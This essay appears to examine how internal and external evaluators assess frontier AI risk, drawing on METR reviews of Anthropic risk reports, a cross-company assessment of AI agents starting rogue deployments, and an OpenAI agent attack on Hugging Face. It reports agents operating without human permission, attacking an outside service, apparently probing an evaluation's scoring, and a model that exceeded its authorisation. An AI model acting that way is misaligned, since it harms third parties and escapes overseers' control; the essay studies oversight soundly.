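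Anthropic had again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the size of the sample, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. In earlier research, METR had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had focused on full automation, although a model that greatly speeds up research without replacing researchers could also be dangerous.

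METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that it could. Anthropic proposed changes to the report section, but the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support inadequate.

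This is another case in which the internal and external evaluators reached the same conclusion, but their disagreement about the argument matters more for deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next report. A developer that reaches a correct conclusion with a bad argument may use the same argument for a later model that can automate research. METR's review also shows the benefit of an outsider having its own evidence. Without that evidence, METR would have had to choose between accepting an argument it thought was weak and rejecting a conclusion that was probably true.

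### When the outsider chooses the question

In an external review, the developer chooses the question beforehand. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was a holistic assessment, so METR could choose its own question. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates without human knowledge or permission.

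Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down, though METR expected this to change substantially within months.

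During the same weeks, METR agreed in its review that a lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic contributed little to the expected risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6. This is compatible with METR's assessment that AI agents might already be able to go rogue, because people might find and stop a small deployment long before it did serious damage. Anthropic had asked how likely a catastrophe was, while METR had asked in its assessment what the agents could start. Someone who read only the review would therefore learn that the risk was very low, but not what the agents might already be able to do.

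METR had received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February, five days before its assessment began, so it didn't approach Anthropic entirely afresh. But it had much better evidence for forming its own judgement than reviewers usually have, and it could compare four companies instead of taking one company's practices as normal. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR is judging its own work here, though it's hard to think of another assessment that is comparably rigorous.

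The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but they could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. METR had sent each of them a private report by then, so a company could have read an alarming assessment of itself and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

METR said that needing good relationships with developers had influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't assume that a company looks good because METR said nothing bad about it.

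### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both reported in August 2026 on the attack OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face was therefore the first outsider to find the problem, although it had no access to OpenAI's systems.

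The investigators from METR and Redwood Research arrived later, knowing that an attack had taken place and who was behind it. Their task was to establish how and why it had happened. They had six days on site, while OpenAI's staff had more than five weeks between discovering their agents' role and publishing a report.

Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the published accounts agree on the basic finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI simply understated the number, because the independent firms could examine the transcripts themselves. But they got the transcripts from OpenAI, so any gap in its records would probably have affected both accounts.

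METR also thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, better protection for the answers might not prevent another attack. This explanation is less certain than the number of agents, because the investigators couldn't properly check their AI analysts' judgements of motive.

The outsiders' report is most useful as a check on whether OpenAI's account was a fair description of evidence that only OpenAI possessed.

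According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that the company had missed. The pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August but was not published until 22 October 2026.

### A competitor and a benchmark owner as outsiders

METR was the external evaluator in most of these cases, so they might be better evidence about METR than about external evaluators in general. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the other's tests.

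Anthropic ran its own internal tests on four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It didn't have to start from an argument that OpenAI had written. Using the same tests for both companies' models also removed one obvious reason for different results, which is that the tests themselves differed.

Other differences remained. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required the models' private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because that model didn't work well with Anthropic's tools. Because Anthropic had better access to its own models and more experience with them, it did not make precise numerical comparisons a priority. That was the right decision, because if its staff had developed their tests by looking for faults in Claude, they might have found more faults in Claude than in an equally flawed OpenAI model.

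Insiders and outsiders can also disagree about which of two accurate results to emphasise. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its model "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score.

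Since the foundation measured both scores, neither side had to trust the other's test. The lower score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions, and the higher one shows what it can do with software designed for it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the higher score, but it would often matter more in a safety evaluation, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would also choose the best software available.

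In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wanted to release a model would have a reason to prefer the lower score from the standard software. If an evaluator publishes both scores and the conditions for each, the developer has less room to choose between them.

### When internal tests stopped a release

Internal teams can also reach conclusions that their employers would rather avoid. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

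The internal team was in the best position to find this problem because it could test the model before release and its result could directly affect the release decision. An outsider who received the model two weeks before launch might have found the same problem but would have had less chance of stopping it from launching. The case is good evidence against the view that conflicts of interest make internal results worthless.

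The decision is weaker evidence about how internal teams usually behave. It came about two months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, when another model that exceeded its authority could have been very expensive for OpenAI, so the company's commercial interest may have favoured caution. An internal team that found a similar problem in a quieter year might have found it harder to persuade its employer to wait.

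### How much the cases prove

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three of its reviews. The models may have been low-risk, so this agreement doesn't show that Anthropic judges risk well or that METR is too lenient.

Suppose a developer rates every model it submits for review as low-risk and is right nine times out of ten. A good reviewer agrees whenever the risk is low and objects to 80% of the dangerous models, while a rubber stamp agrees with everything. The good reviewer will agree with the developer 92% of the time, and three times in a row with probability 0.92³, or about 78%. If a reviewer was equally likely to be either at the start, three agreements raise the probability that it is a rubber stamp from 50% to only 56%.

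METR's objections are much better evidence of its independence than its verdicts are. A reviewer that approved reports automatically wouldn't have exposed the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, questioned the staff survey or called an argument inadequate while accepting its conclusion. But the objections can't show how METR would act if it believed a model was too dangerous to release, because it has not said so in any of its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

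Three of the four errors in Anthropic's work made its models look safer. Anthropic understated the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, described the first survey in a way that left out five contrary answers, and counted a missing answer in the other survey as a "no". The fourth error, the flawed stealth test, made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. One would expect this pattern from confirmation bias, but if errors were equally likely in either direction, at least three out of four would be reassuring about 31% of the time. METR was also reviewing arguments for safety, so it had more reason to look for false reassurance than for false alarms.

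The cases can't show whether insiders or outsiders did better overall. METR had about ten weeks for the 2025 review, two weeks to draft its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, and six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. It could question Anthropic's staff in one case, test models itself in another, and do little more than read transcripts in a third. Its staff also knew more about Anthropic with each case. If METR found more in one case than in another, any of these differences could be the reason.

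The cases suggest which activities were useful. METR discovered the problem with the training pressure by asking a direct question and following up. It could assess Opus 4.6's research abilities despite a weak report because it had run its own tests. It found the faults in the surveys by comparing Anthropic's summary with the original answers. An external evaluator needs access to more than the final report to do any of this. An internal team could do it too, but may have less reason to question a colleague's assurance.

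These cases are not a random sample. A developer usually has to invite the evaluator, and the developers that invite METR may be the ones with the least to hide. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of the Opus 4.6 report, and any company could have withdrawn from the Frontier Risk Report without any public record, so the worst results were the least likely to become public. Internal successes are also hard to see, because a fault that a team finds and fixes early may never appear in a system card or a newspaper.

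Outside review of this kind also isn't yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, although SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's three published reviews from METR are a better record than most developers have, but readers can't learn from them what an outsider would have found in the chapters that nobody outside the company examined.
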